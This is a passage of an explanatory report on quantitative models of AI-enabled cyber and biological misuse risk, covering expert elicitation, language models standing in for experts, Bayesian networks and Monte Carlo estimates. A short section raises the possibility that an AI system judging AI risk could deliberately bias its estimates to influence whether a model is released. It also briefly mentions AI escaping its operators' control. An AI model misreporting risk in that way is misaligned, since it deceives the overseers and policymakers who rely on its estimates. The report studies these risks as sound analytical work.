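2. The organisers compare the answers and lead a discussion that concentrates on the largest disagreements.
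3. Each expert makes a second set of estimates, but doesn't have to change anything or agree with the others.
4. The organisers combine the second set.

The experts first work alone so that a confident speaker can't influence them before they have formed a view. The discussion that follows may reveal that two experts disagree only because they imagined different companies. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, question the experts' reasoning during the discussion. The organisers also give the experts forecasting advice and short exercises in judging their own confidence.

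For every estimate, the expert gives four numbers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the two limits. Considering both extremes first is meant to reduce overconfidence. The confidence figure is necessary because people understand "plausible" differently. An expert who gives a range of 20% to 60% with 50% confidence is much more uncertain than one who gives the same range with 95% confidence.

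The range describes uncertainty about a step's average success rate across attacks. An expert who is almost certain that a step succeeds in half of all attacks might give a range from 48% to 52%, even though nobody could predict the outcome of any single attack.

This takes a lot of work. The scenario for ransomware attacks on small companies has ten values to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert makes 50 estimates per round. Nine experts make 900 estimates over two rounds, each with a range and most with a written explanation. To save time, Murray and colleagues don't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, because AI can't raise those success rates much.

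### Where nine experts disagreed

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its study of this scenario, and nine took part. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the probability that a step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

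Part of this difference may arise because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds half the time, no expert can claim that AI will more than double its success rate. The number of attackers has no such limit, so one expert can expect a 10% increase while another expects a tenfold one. Murray and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they also think experts are unsure what success at very hard tasks means for real attacks.

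Either way, the finding shows that better evidence would help most in estimating how many people would turn to crime if it became easier, and how many attacks a gang would launch with faster tools. Benchmarks and cyber ranges provide almost no information about either number, because they measure whether an AI system can complete a step. Interviews with former criminals and data from police investigations would be more directly relevant than another hacking test.

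Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as one might expect if they knew that equally informed colleagues saw things differently. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of a range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts tended to widen their ranges when they disagreed and others hardly did. This doesn't show who was right, because the whole group could be wrong.

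Some answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. In a group of nine, one such answer can noticeably shift an average, so the organisers use the median (the middle value) when they prepare the discussion.

The estimates also rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest BountyBench task than they did across the Cybench tasks. BountyBench may be more relevant to real attacks, or the five tasks chosen from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. The study can't show which explanation is right. It also relied on volunteers and covered a single scenario, so the pattern of disagreement it found may not hold for state espionage or biological weapons.

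### Language models in place of experts

The nine scenarios contain thousands of values, far more than human experts could estimate in a reasonable time. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for using language models instead, because they have learned from a great deal of technical writing, they work quickly and cheaply, and others can repeat and inspect the process.

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts. One was a "red team operator" experienced in testing large companies' defences and interested in stealth. The model received a description of the expert, the scenario and the baseline. It then had to analyse the benchmark task, set a plausible range, check whether its estimate made sense and give a final answer. The team used only one round, because a second didn't noticeably improve the results. One human expert then looked through all the simulated estimates for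 implausible values. The risk models use these estimates in eight of the nine scenarios.

In early tests, the simulated experts showed several signs of competence. They could judge roughly how hard a Cybench task was from its description, gave higher estimates when the AI system was more capable, and responded sensibly when the team changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences. Murray and colleagues also compared them with two groups of human experts. The trend in the simulated experts' estimates and their reasoning closely matched only one of the groups. A simulated panel can hardly match two human groups that differ, so whether it agrees with human experts depends on which experts the analyst asks.

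The comparison for the ransomware scenario is more informative, because the nine human experts had estimated the same values. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. A risk model multiplies its quantities, so these gaps can grow quickly. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% lower, the result would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3% of the human figure. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

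The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues accept that this may reflect a lack of variety, since one language model played all five parts. The human experts became more uncertain about extreme outcomes as the imagined AI system became more capable, which is reasonable for abilities nobody has seen yet, but the simulated experts did not. A reader who sees only the simulated experts' narrow ranges could mistake five similar answers from one model for strong evidence.

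The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system. This is inconsistent, because they were told that the system could also do all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model simulating the experts may have given too much weight to how closely a task resembled the attack step, or that its estimates may have reflected the difficulty of the tasks more accurately than the researchers' own ranking. They also note that the human experts saw all five tasks at once, which could have prompted them to give steadily rising estimates.

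Such low estimates help explain why two of the nine scenarios show less risk with AI than without it, as does a tendency to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower ones. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but a gang would probably stop using a tool that made it less successful.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that simulated experts can give coherent and plausible estimates, but that nobody has shown the estimates to be accurate in absolute terms. They also cite Selby and colleagues, who found that language models favour well-documented subjects and that different models give inconsistent answers. Both problems would be worse for a new kind of attack than for ransomware, which thousands of articles describe.

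Until better evidence exists, an analyst could use simulated experts mainly to estimate probabilities, where they have come close to human judgement, and save the human experts' time for estimating quantities. This suggestion rests on a comparison for a single scenario.

### When AI systems judge AI risk

Jackson and colleagues point out that using a language model to estimate the danger of language models is circular. An AI system may share the blind spots of the system it assesses, because developers build both in similar ways and train them on similar text. Someone could also manipulate the training data to change the estimates. A more capable system might bias its estimates on purpose if it recognised that they would affect whether a developer can release an AI model.

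Jackson and colleagues don't think this rules the method out, since human experts are scarce and also have biases. They call for stricter tests, several independent methods and human oversight. Murray and colleagues argue that a simulated expert only has to match human forecasters to be useful, because the time and money saved would allow many more estimates.

The reply is strongest when humans have estimated some of the same values, because a shared bias would then appear as a gap between the two sets. In SaferAI's comparison, the language model gave much lower estimates of the danger. The more cautious human experts gave similar figures, so the gap isn't evidence of deliberate bias. But a developer that relied on simulated experts alone would get a lower risk estimate even if nobody manipulated it.

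The objection is harder to answer when no human estimates exist and no events can settle the matter, as with AI systems that escape their operators' control. An analyst can reduce the problem by using models from several developers, including older ones, and by publishing their reasoning so others can challenge it, but neither measure would reveal a mistake that all the models share.

Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to trust forecasts from human experts more than those from language models, even if the models turn out to be just as accurate.

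### A disappearing baseline

All these methods compare a world with AI to one without it, and the world without it is becoming harder to observe. Criminals are adopting AI in ways that outsiders can't easily see, such as translating messages or correcting code. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on attacks carried out without advanced AI to become increasingly hard to find.

Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 3% with it. If half of the attacks already involve AI, the recorded success rate will be 2.5%. An analyst who uses this as the baseline without AI will estimate an uplift of half a percentage point, although the true figure is a full point. Once every attacker uses AI, the recorded rate will be 3% and the estimated uplift will be zero.

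SaferAI tried to avoid this by relying mostly on records from before criminals widely used AI. Murray and colleagues define their baseline as a world where AI cannot do even the easiest of the chosen benchmark tasks, and note that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. They still had to assume that such systems gave attackers a negligible advantage. Some of their evidence, including the figure on suspicious scripts, also dates from early 2025.

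Older records reflect less use of AI, but they also reflect older defences and criminal habits, and ransom payments can change greatly from one year to the next. If companies have improved their backups since 2023, the success rate from that year will be higher than today's would be without AI, and an analyst who uses it as the baseline will underestimate what AI adds.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that controlled studies with recruited participants may become the only way to measure uplift. In these studies, researchers can make sure that one group works without AI. But the studies can only measure how well people perform a task. They can't show how many gangs a criminal market would have without AI, and the nine experts disagreed most about quantities of this kind. To estimate them, analysts will need to know how many of today's attackers use AI and what they use it for. Police and security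 companies could record this for each incident they investigate.

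## Combining the estimates into one figure

Once the analyst has a value for every input, with AI and without it, one formula gives the yearly harm from a scenario:

harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success

The first two factors give the number of attacks in a year, and the third gives the share that succeed. In the general version of the formula, Murray and colleagues replace the first two factors with the frequency of the event that starts the path to harm. The multiplication is easy, but the combined figure is hard to get right when inputs depend on each other, when the model leaves out some routes to harm, or when rare losses are far larger than the usual ones.

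### Small changes that multiply

The table applies the formula to the payment-fraud tree. All the numbers are invented.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Chance of finding the right employee | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of winning their trust | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Chance that the company authorises the payment | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
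| Chance of moving the money before a recall | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Loss per successful fraud | $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.2 |
| **Harm per year** | **$1.2 million** | **$5.83 million** | **4.86** |

Without AI, the groups make 200 attempts a year and 6% succeed (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6), which results in 12 frauds. With AI, they make 450 attempts and 10.8% succeed, which results in about 49. The harm is 4.86 times as high, although no single input doubled and each change could reasonably be called modest on its own.

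Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to find out which inputs drive an increase. When the inputs are multiplied together, this amounts to comparing the logarithms of their ratios. In the fraud example, the overall chance of success rose 1.8-fold and accounts for 37% of the increase. The number of groups and the attempts per group account for about a quarter each, and the loss per fraud for 12%. These shares depend on how the analyst combines the inputs. An analyst who counted groups and attempts together as "volume" would call volume the main cause, since it would account for just over half of the increase.

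The figures with AI assume that every group can use the AI system. Murray and colleagues suggest that later models could include a factor for the chance that attackers get access, which they left out because determined attackers can currently get past most safeguards. An analyst who adds this factor should apply it only to the $4.63 million of harm that AI adds, not to the full $5.83 million, because groups without access would still cause the same harm as before. If half the groups get access, the harm is about $3.5 million, which is the original $1.2 million plus half of $4.63 million.

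### Steps that depend on each other

For steps that must all succeed (an AND gate), the formula is

P(all succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Each probability after the first has to be conditional on the earlier steps having worked. In the payment-fraud tree, for example, a good imitation of the director's voice can help with two steps.

A Bayesian network can represent this link. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it, and the analyst gives each variable a probability for every state of the variables that point to it. Here the new variable is whether the criminal has a convincing imitation of the voice. Suppose that in the case with AI, half of all attempts have one:

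| | Wins trust | Payment authorised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing voice | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| No convincing voice | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.39 |

The averages for the two steps are still 0.5 and 0.6. Multiplying them gives 0.30, but the true chance of completing both steps is 0.39, so the yearly harm rises from $5.83 million to about $7.6 million.

The analyst can also use the network to update probabilities when new evidence arrives. Learning that a criminal won the employee's trust raises the chance that the criminal had a convincing voice from 50% to 80%, and the chance that the company authorises the payment from 60% to 78%. Multiplying the 0.5 chance of winning trust by 0.78 gives 0.39 again. The AND formula therefore works without a network if the expert estimates how often companies authorise a payment *once the employee trusts the criminal*.

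Murray and colleagues ask their experts to assume, for each step, that the previous one succeeded. In their networks, the AI system's benchmark score has arrows to the attack steps and to quantities such as the number of attackers. An analyst can enter one score, or several with a probability for each if the system's ability is uncertain, and the network recalculates the rest. The shared score accounts for links between steps that arise because a more capable AI system helps at several of them. The networks include other links, such as those created by a target's poor security throughout, only if the experts allow for them in their answers. Murray and colleagues designed the networks to calculate the chance that the whole attack works, and warn that they can't be used for every calculation, such as how likely one step is given that another succeeded.

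### The cost of assuming independence

Treating linked inputs as independent can change a result severalfold. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of success. The average for each step is 50%. If the four are independent, the average chance of completing the attack is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

Now suppose that all four depend on the same unknown, such as whether the AI system can keep up a deception for weeks. They are then either all 20% or all 80%, and the average is

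(0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴) / 2 = (0.0016 + 0.4096) / 2 = 0.2056

The second result is 3.3 times the first, although the average for each step is the same.

Disagreement between experts can cause the same error. Suppose one expert gives 20% for each of four steps and another gives 80%. Averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying gives 0.0625, while multiplying each expert's answers and then averaging gives 0.2056. Murray and colleagues avoid the mistake by taking all the values in each calculation from one expert. This preserves the difference between generally optimistic and pessimistic experts, but it doesn't account for links between one expert's uncertainties about different steps.

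Dependence between steps can also lower the combined probability. If one step has a 20% chance of success whenever the other has 80%, the chance of completing both is 16%. Treating the steps as independent, with an average chance of 50% each, would give 25%.

For alternatives, any one of which is enough (an OR gate), the formula for two independent events is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

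The last term removes the cases in which both happen, which the sum would count twice. In payment fraud, the criminal keeps the money if the company reports the fraud too late or the bank acts too slowly. If the chances are 50% and 20%, the result is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1, or the 60% used above. But if both delays happen at weekends, and the bank is slow only when the company is also late, the chance is 50%. Positive links therefore raise the result at an AND gate and lower it at an OR gate, so an analyst can't correct for them by adding the same margin everywhere.

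### Allowing for paths that nobody modelled

The leak term, which covers routes that aren't in the tree, enters the calculation as one more alternative:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − P(modelled routes)) × (1 − P(leak))

In the fraud example without AI, the modelled routes have a 6% chance of success. Adding a 2% leak raises the total chance to 7.9% and the yearly harm from $1.2 million to about $1.58 million.

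The effect on uplift depends on whether AI also helps with the missing routes. If the leak stays at 2%, the harm with AI is about $6.8 million, or 4.3 times the baseline instead of 4.86. If it rises to 5%, the harm is about $8.2 million, or 5.2 times the baseline. Setting the leak to zero, as SaferAI did in its first models, always underestimates the harm in a scenario, but can underestimate or overestimate the uplift.

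Past cases can help set the leak for the baseline. If the modelled steps imply that 6% of attempts succeed but reliable records show 8%, a leak of about 2% would explain the gap, though the estimates for the steps may instead be too low. No such records exist for attacks with new AI systems, so the analyst needs to ask experts how much AI would help with methods outside the tree.

### Monte Carlo simulation

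So far each input has had a single value, but experts give ranges. Using all the lowest values and then all the highest would produce an absurdly wide result, because it is unlikely that every input is at its extreme at once. Monte Carlo simulation gives a more realistic range. In the version Murray and colleagues use, the computer does the following:

1. Fit a curve to each expert's range and best guess for each input.
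2. Pick one expert at random.
3. Draw one value for each input from that expert's curves.
4. Combine the values into a yearly harm.
5. Repeat the last three steps many times, 100,000 in the published ransomware example, and sort the results.

The middle result is the median. The result that only 5% of runs exceed is the 95th percentile. Murray and colleagues use beta curves for probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1. For quantities they use a related curve called PERT, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m*, a highest value *b* and an average of

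(a + 4m + b) / 6

If the number of criminal groups is most likely 20, but could be as low as 10 or as high as 90, the average is (10 + 4 × 20 + 90) / 6, or 30. The average is well above the most likely value because the range extends much further above that value than below it. Experts tend to state the most likely value when asked for a best guess. Murray and colleagues consider it statistically unsound to combine these guesses directly, and use them only to fit the curves.

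Their scenario for ransomware attacks on small companies shows the difference. For the baseline, they estimate that 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, of which $650,000 is recovery and $165,000 is the expected ransom. The ransom figure is based on about 30% of victims paying and an assumed average payment of $550,000. Simple multiplication gives a total loss of $102 million a year. The next table shows simulated results for attackers who use the best AI systems of October 2025, based on estimates from simulated experts.

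| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $279,000 | $703,000 | $1.84 million |
| Total harm per year | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

The most likely total with AI, $103 million, can't be compared directly with the $102 million without it, because the first is the peak of a simulated curve and the second is a product of best guesses. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that AI adds nothing. Multiplying the most likely values in the table, with an allowance for ransoms, would give less than $40 million. For a consistent comparison, Murray and colleagues divide the average of the simulation with AI by the average of the simulation without it.

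The 95th percentile of the total is about 200 times the 5th. Combining all the low values in the first four rows, and then all the high values, would have given a range of about 29,000-fold. The simulation gives a narrower range because high draws for some inputs usually coincide with low draws for others. This narrowing is justified only to the extent that the inputs vary independently. If each group attacks more often when there are more criminal groups, the true range is wider.

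With enough evidence, the output can support the kind of claim Murray and colleagues want from risk models, such as 90% confidence that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. They believe ranges and simulation make confident claims about the total possible even though each input is uncertain. The ransomware example supports only very loose claims, such as that the expected harm is probably between $9 million and $1.75 billion a year.

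### Why extreme losses tend to be too low

The range in the table describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much harm one bad year could bring. A 95th percentile of $1.75 billion means that, according to the model, there is a 5% chance that the long-run average is higher. It does not mean that losses will exceed $1.75 billion in one year out of twenty.

Experts who estimate an average loss per attack have to mentally account for rare disasters, which is hard. Suppose one successful payment fraud in a thousand bankrupts a large company and costs $100 million, while the others cost $100,000 each. The average loss is then about $200,000, twice the usual loss. With 12 successful frauds a year, such a disaster would happen about once in 83 years. An expert who relied on a decade of cases would probably never have seen one and would estimate about half the true average.

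Murray and colleagues expect the damage per attack to follow this pattern, with rare catastrophes contributing a large part of the expected harm. The PERT curve makes the problem worse if experts set their ranges too low, because no run of the simulation can exceed the curve's fixed maximum. Murray and colleagues think modelling the extremes separately would probably give better estimates. An analyst could ask experts how often an attack costs more than, say, $50 million and how much such an attack costs on average, then add the result to the ordinary losses. The answers would also give the chance of exceeding a particular loss, which decision-makers may find more useful than an average.

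### What SaferAI's nine models found

SaferAI ran its nine cyber models at two levels of AI ability. The lower level represents the best benchmark results of October 2025, and the upper level a system that reliably solves every task in Cybench and BountyBench. Expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the lower level, and it was higher still at the upper level. Newer systems have solved every Cybench task in Anthropic's tests, so the upper level is now more relevant for inputs tied to that benchmark.

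Harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because of the narrow ranges that Murray and colleagues noticed in the simulated experts' estimates. In the earlier example, the number of criminal groups ranged from 10 to 90, with a most likely value of 20 and an average of 30. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 22 but gives a range from 15 to 35, the average drops to 23, even though the expert's view is that AI attracts more criminals. A fall in these models is therefore weak evidence that AI reduces harm, and the same effect could hide some of the uplift in the other scenarios.

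The largest increase at the lower level was in phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts pointed out that existing AI systems could already write personalised messages and gather information about victims. Otherwise, the models showed no clear relationship between the attackers' skill and the benefit they got from AI.

In some scenarios, AI caused the increase mainly by raising the chance of success, and in others mainly by raising the number of attackers or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because the simulated experts thought that more attacks would attract the police and that groups lacked the infrastructure to launch them. In the scenario where criminals buy stolen passwords and extort their victims, AI did not improve the chance of success, but the number of attacks rose enough to increase the total harm. A test that measured only whether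 AI helps an attack succeed would not have detected that increase.

AI made the most difference to three attack steps: getting into the network, running malicious code and causing the final damage. The detailed results also showed a notable effect on moving through the network and gaining higher permissions. AI's effect varied a lot, and in some scenarios the chance of getting into the network fell even though total harm rose.

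The paired scenarios with small and large targets gave mixed evidence on whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. The ransomware models showed little sign of this, since the number of groups attacking small companies grew while the number attacking large ones barely changed. For infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more for large facilities than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks rose less. Murray and colleagues conclude that the question needs a more direct model.

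The uncertainty grew with the AI system's ability in almost every scenario. All four factors contributed similar amounts, so better evidence about one would not reduce the total much. The even split may partly reflect how the simulated experts answer, since the human experts disagreed mainly about quantities. The human estimates for ransomware against small companies also produced a much more lopsided result, with more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes below the average, so a small share of very bad outcomes determined the headline figure.

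Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They describe the results as illustrative rather than a forecast, but useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. But if the shape of a range can turn an increase into a decrease, it can also change which of two scenarios ranks higher, so an analyst should check whether a ranking stays the same when the baseline ranges and the ranges with AI have similar shapes.

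### A simpler model for computer worms

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without the attacker having to break into each one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI study by Halstead and Righetti (2026), estimates the economic harm from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. It estimates that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively.

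Both worms used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Halstead and Righetti conclude that producing such code, which they call an "elite exploit", is the main obstacle for most attackers. An elite exploit needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker extensive remote control and works against more than ten million systems. They asked how the risk would change if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one alone in three months. They assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

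Their risk model has five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members are capable of launching a worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to. The result, *p*, is the chance of an attack from that class in a year. They then combine the classes:

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄) × (1 − p₅)

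Multiplying the chance of at least one major attack by the damage gives the expected damage from the first attack. In an invented example, suppose the chances for the five classes are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 5% without the new capability. The chance of at least one attack is then 15%. If the chances with the capability are 10%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 5%, the chance of at least one attack is 71%. Adding the second set would give 105%, which is impossible.

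The chance of at least one event is a suitable measure when events are rare. With 12 successful payment frauds in an average year, that chance is close to 100% and therefore uninformative, so the expected number is the better measure. Major worms are so rare that the first one matters most. Halstead and Righetti also stop at the first attack because it could either prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

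The model leaves out the number of attackers, which SaferAI estimates separately. Halstead and Righetti treat everyone in a class as equally capable, so the class either has the ability or lacks it. Suppose ten hackers are willing to release a worm and each has an independent 25% chance of being able to build one. The chance that at least one of them can is 94%, but treating them as a single unit gives 25%. The omission could make the estimated risk from large classes much too low. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate number for each class might have been better.

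The researchers took the inputs from their own judgement and from a survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, which had 21 responses in the first wave and 17 in the second. They set the damage themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion, and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Switching between the two families of curves they tried typically changed the median by less than 20%. In the model, the new AI capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

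### Asking for the total directly

Halstead and Righetti also asked the respondents to estimate the overall risk without using the model. Comparing the two sets of answers could reveal whether the model had left out something the respondents considered important. The table gives the median answers for 2026.

| Estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, with the new capability | 41% | 15% |
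| Increase over the baseline chance | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with the new capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The direct answers imply that risk would rise roughly three- to fivefold. They only weakly support the model, because the same small group supplied many of its inputs and had read a 16-page version of the study beforehand. Despite the agreement on the total, respondents differed widely on how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are, and the estimates differ on which attackers account for most of the danger. Two people can reach the same total from opposite assumptions, and they would then recommend different safeguards.

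The baseline figures of $10 billion and $15 billion look too high. Two major worms since 2009 have caused damage averaging roughly $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti call the survey's baseline implausible. One likely cause is the method of calculation. Respondents gave a probability for each range of damage, and the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion a year to the expected damage, at least as much as the historical average. People find it hard to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, but the choice changes this range's contribution a hundredfold. Asking only for averages will probably miss extreme losses, while asking about them directly may produce answers that dominate the total. Reporting the total with and without the most extreme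 range would show readers how much that range contributes.

### Comparing the two approaches

The two studies differ in what they count as well as in how they calculate it.

| | SaferAI's cyber models | GovAI's worm model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | All successful attacks of one type in a year | The first major worm in a year |
| Attackers | Number of attackers and attempts by each | Chance that somebody in a class is willing |
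| Path to harm | Up to 14 steps | One main obstacle |
| Effect of AI on damage per attack | Estimated | None |
| AI ability | Tasks solved in two benchmarks | Result of an imagined study of hackers |
| Source of most estimates | Language models simulating experts | The researchers and a survey |
| Example of a result | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year from ransomware against small companies | $1 billion to $10 billion a year added by AI |

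The figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that worms are the greater danger. The ransomware figures include the baseline and assume AI systems that existed in October 2025, while the worm figures cover only the increase over the baseline and assume a capability that AI did not have at the time of the survey. Both results are imprecise, and SaferAI's extra detail did not produce a more precise total. The 90% ranges in the worm model span between one and two orders of magnitude, only slightly narrower than the 200-fold range for ransomware.

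Halstead and Righetti argue for simple models because these often forecast as well as complex ones when data are sparse. Simple models also have fewer inputs that may depend on each other, and they leave the researcher fewer choices that readers can't easily check. These are good reasons to prefer one for a rough total. A detailed model is more useful for deciding what to do, because an analyst can't tell from the worm model whether better backups would prevent more harm than faster detection. An analyst could build both kinds of model for the same scenario, since a large gap between their totals would point to a missing route or a dependence between steps.

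Neither study models in detail how defenders would use AI. Halstead and Righetti expect AI that finds software flaws to raise the risk from worms for up to about three months after its release, because attackers can use it immediately while users take time to install patches. They consider the longer-term effect unclear, since software companies could also use AI to remove flaws before selling a product. A yearly figure that leaves out these fixes may be accurate for the first months but too high later.

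The worm estimates are also conditional on AI giving many hackers the ability to develop elite exploits, so a forecast would have to multiply the added harm by the chance that this happens. If that chance were 30% for the coming year, for example, $5 billion of added harm would become $1.5 billion. The median respondents expected the capability around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider that forecast conservative because Claude Mythos produced working attack code far more often than earlier models. They did not test Mythos in depth, but find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of similar ability, without safeguards, would meet their condition.

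## Modelling biological misuse and loss of control

Ransomware is common enough for analysts to compare at least part of a risk model with recorded losses. They can't do this for an epidemic started deliberately with a lab-made virus, or for a catastrophe caused by an AI system that escapes its operators' control, because neither has happened. For biology, analysts can still gather evidence about separate parts of the path to harm, such as how many people have the necessary training and how deadly natural epidemics are. They have less evidence for loss of control, because the AI system is itself the source of the danger and a world without AI offers no comparison.

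### What a history without attacks can show

Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. Suppose a certain kind of attack has not happened in 50 years. The probability of that would be 93% if the chance of an attack were 0.15% a year, and still 61% if it were 1% a year. With 95% confidence, the record rules out only yearly chances above about 6%. Waiting for new data would not help much, because even at 1% a year, the next ten years would probably pass without an attack.

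Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. This suggests that few people with relevant training want to cause such harm, so a sceptic could argue that AI adds little by teaching the skills to more people.

Even if few capable people intend harm, attempts can become more frequent as more people become capable. If one in ten million capable people makes an attempt each year, 100,000 capable people would make an average of one attempt a century, and a million would make one a decade. This tenfold increase assumes that newly capable people are as likely to make an attempt as those who were already capable, which nobody has measured.

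Even the number of capable people is hard to establish. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a science policy organisation, said that a credible baseline is difficult to set because biological data vary and because tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, plays a role.

### From novices' success to the chance of an epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Attacks by states and attacks with anthrax need separate models. Like the worm model by Halstead and Righetti, this model estimates what would happen if AI reached a stated level of ability.

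Righetti defines that level by two test results. In a laboratory trial, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of people with a STEM bachelor's degree who can make a virus as complex as influenza. AI also helps people write attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory. Righetti combines them because many of the experts he interviewed said that no single technical step blocks every attempt, so removing several obstacles could have a much larger effect than removing one.

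The risk model multiplies six quantities:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempts × escalation × deaths per epidemic

Operational success is the chance that someone who could make the virus under ideal conditions could also carry out the plan in the real world without being stopped. Escalation is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. Righetti rates the available evidence as high for the number of people and the deaths per epidemic, medium for operational success, and low for the other three.

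The table gives his central values for three groups. Where AI changes a value, the second figure is the value with AI. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Could also carry out the plan | 67% | 33% | 33% |
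| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Successful releases per 1,000 years | 6, then 12 | 2, then 44 | 0.7, then 13 |

Righetti puts the chance of escalation at 20%. Adding the three groups and multiplying by 20% gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it. Righetti's simulation gives 0.15% and 1.0%. (His summary table describes the third row as people who would be caught, but he defines the quantity as a success rate, and the 1.0% fits that reading better.)

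Without AI, the PhDs account for about 70% of the successful releases. With AI, their share falls to 18%, and STEM graduates account for 63%. The result therefore depends heavily on how often people with less training would attempt an attack, and Righetti considers the evidence on this weak.

### Which assumptions carry the result

A trial with STEM graduates would measure only the rise from 1% to 11% in the second row. If nothing else changed, that rise would increase the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.17% to 0.57%, about a third of the full increase. The rest comes from assumptions about the other two groups and about intent.

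In the model, AI doubles the rate of attempts among people without a PhD. Without that increase, the figure with AI would be 0.8% instead of 1.4%. Righetti says elsewhere in the report that help with planning affects operational success, but the summary table gives operational success the same value with and without AI. The benefit of better planning seems to be counted in the number of attempts instead, so anyone using the model should check this step first.

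The chance of escalation, by contrast, is the same with and without AI. If it were 2% instead of 20%, both risk estimates would fall tenfold, but AI would still multiply the risk by the same amount. The simulated ranges overlap, at 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it, but much of their spread comes from uncertainties that affect both, so the overlap does not imply that AI may make no difference. The estimate of the relative increase therefore deserves more confidence than the estimate of either risk level.

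Righetti's median estimate of expected deaths is 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 with it. The simulated ranges are roughly 150 to 35,000 and 1,200 to 305,000. The means would be higher because rare, very large outcomes pull them up. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for skewed quantities, the means would be about four times the medians. In a scenario where AI also helps identify new viruses that could cause an epidemic, the median rises to 50,000 deaths.

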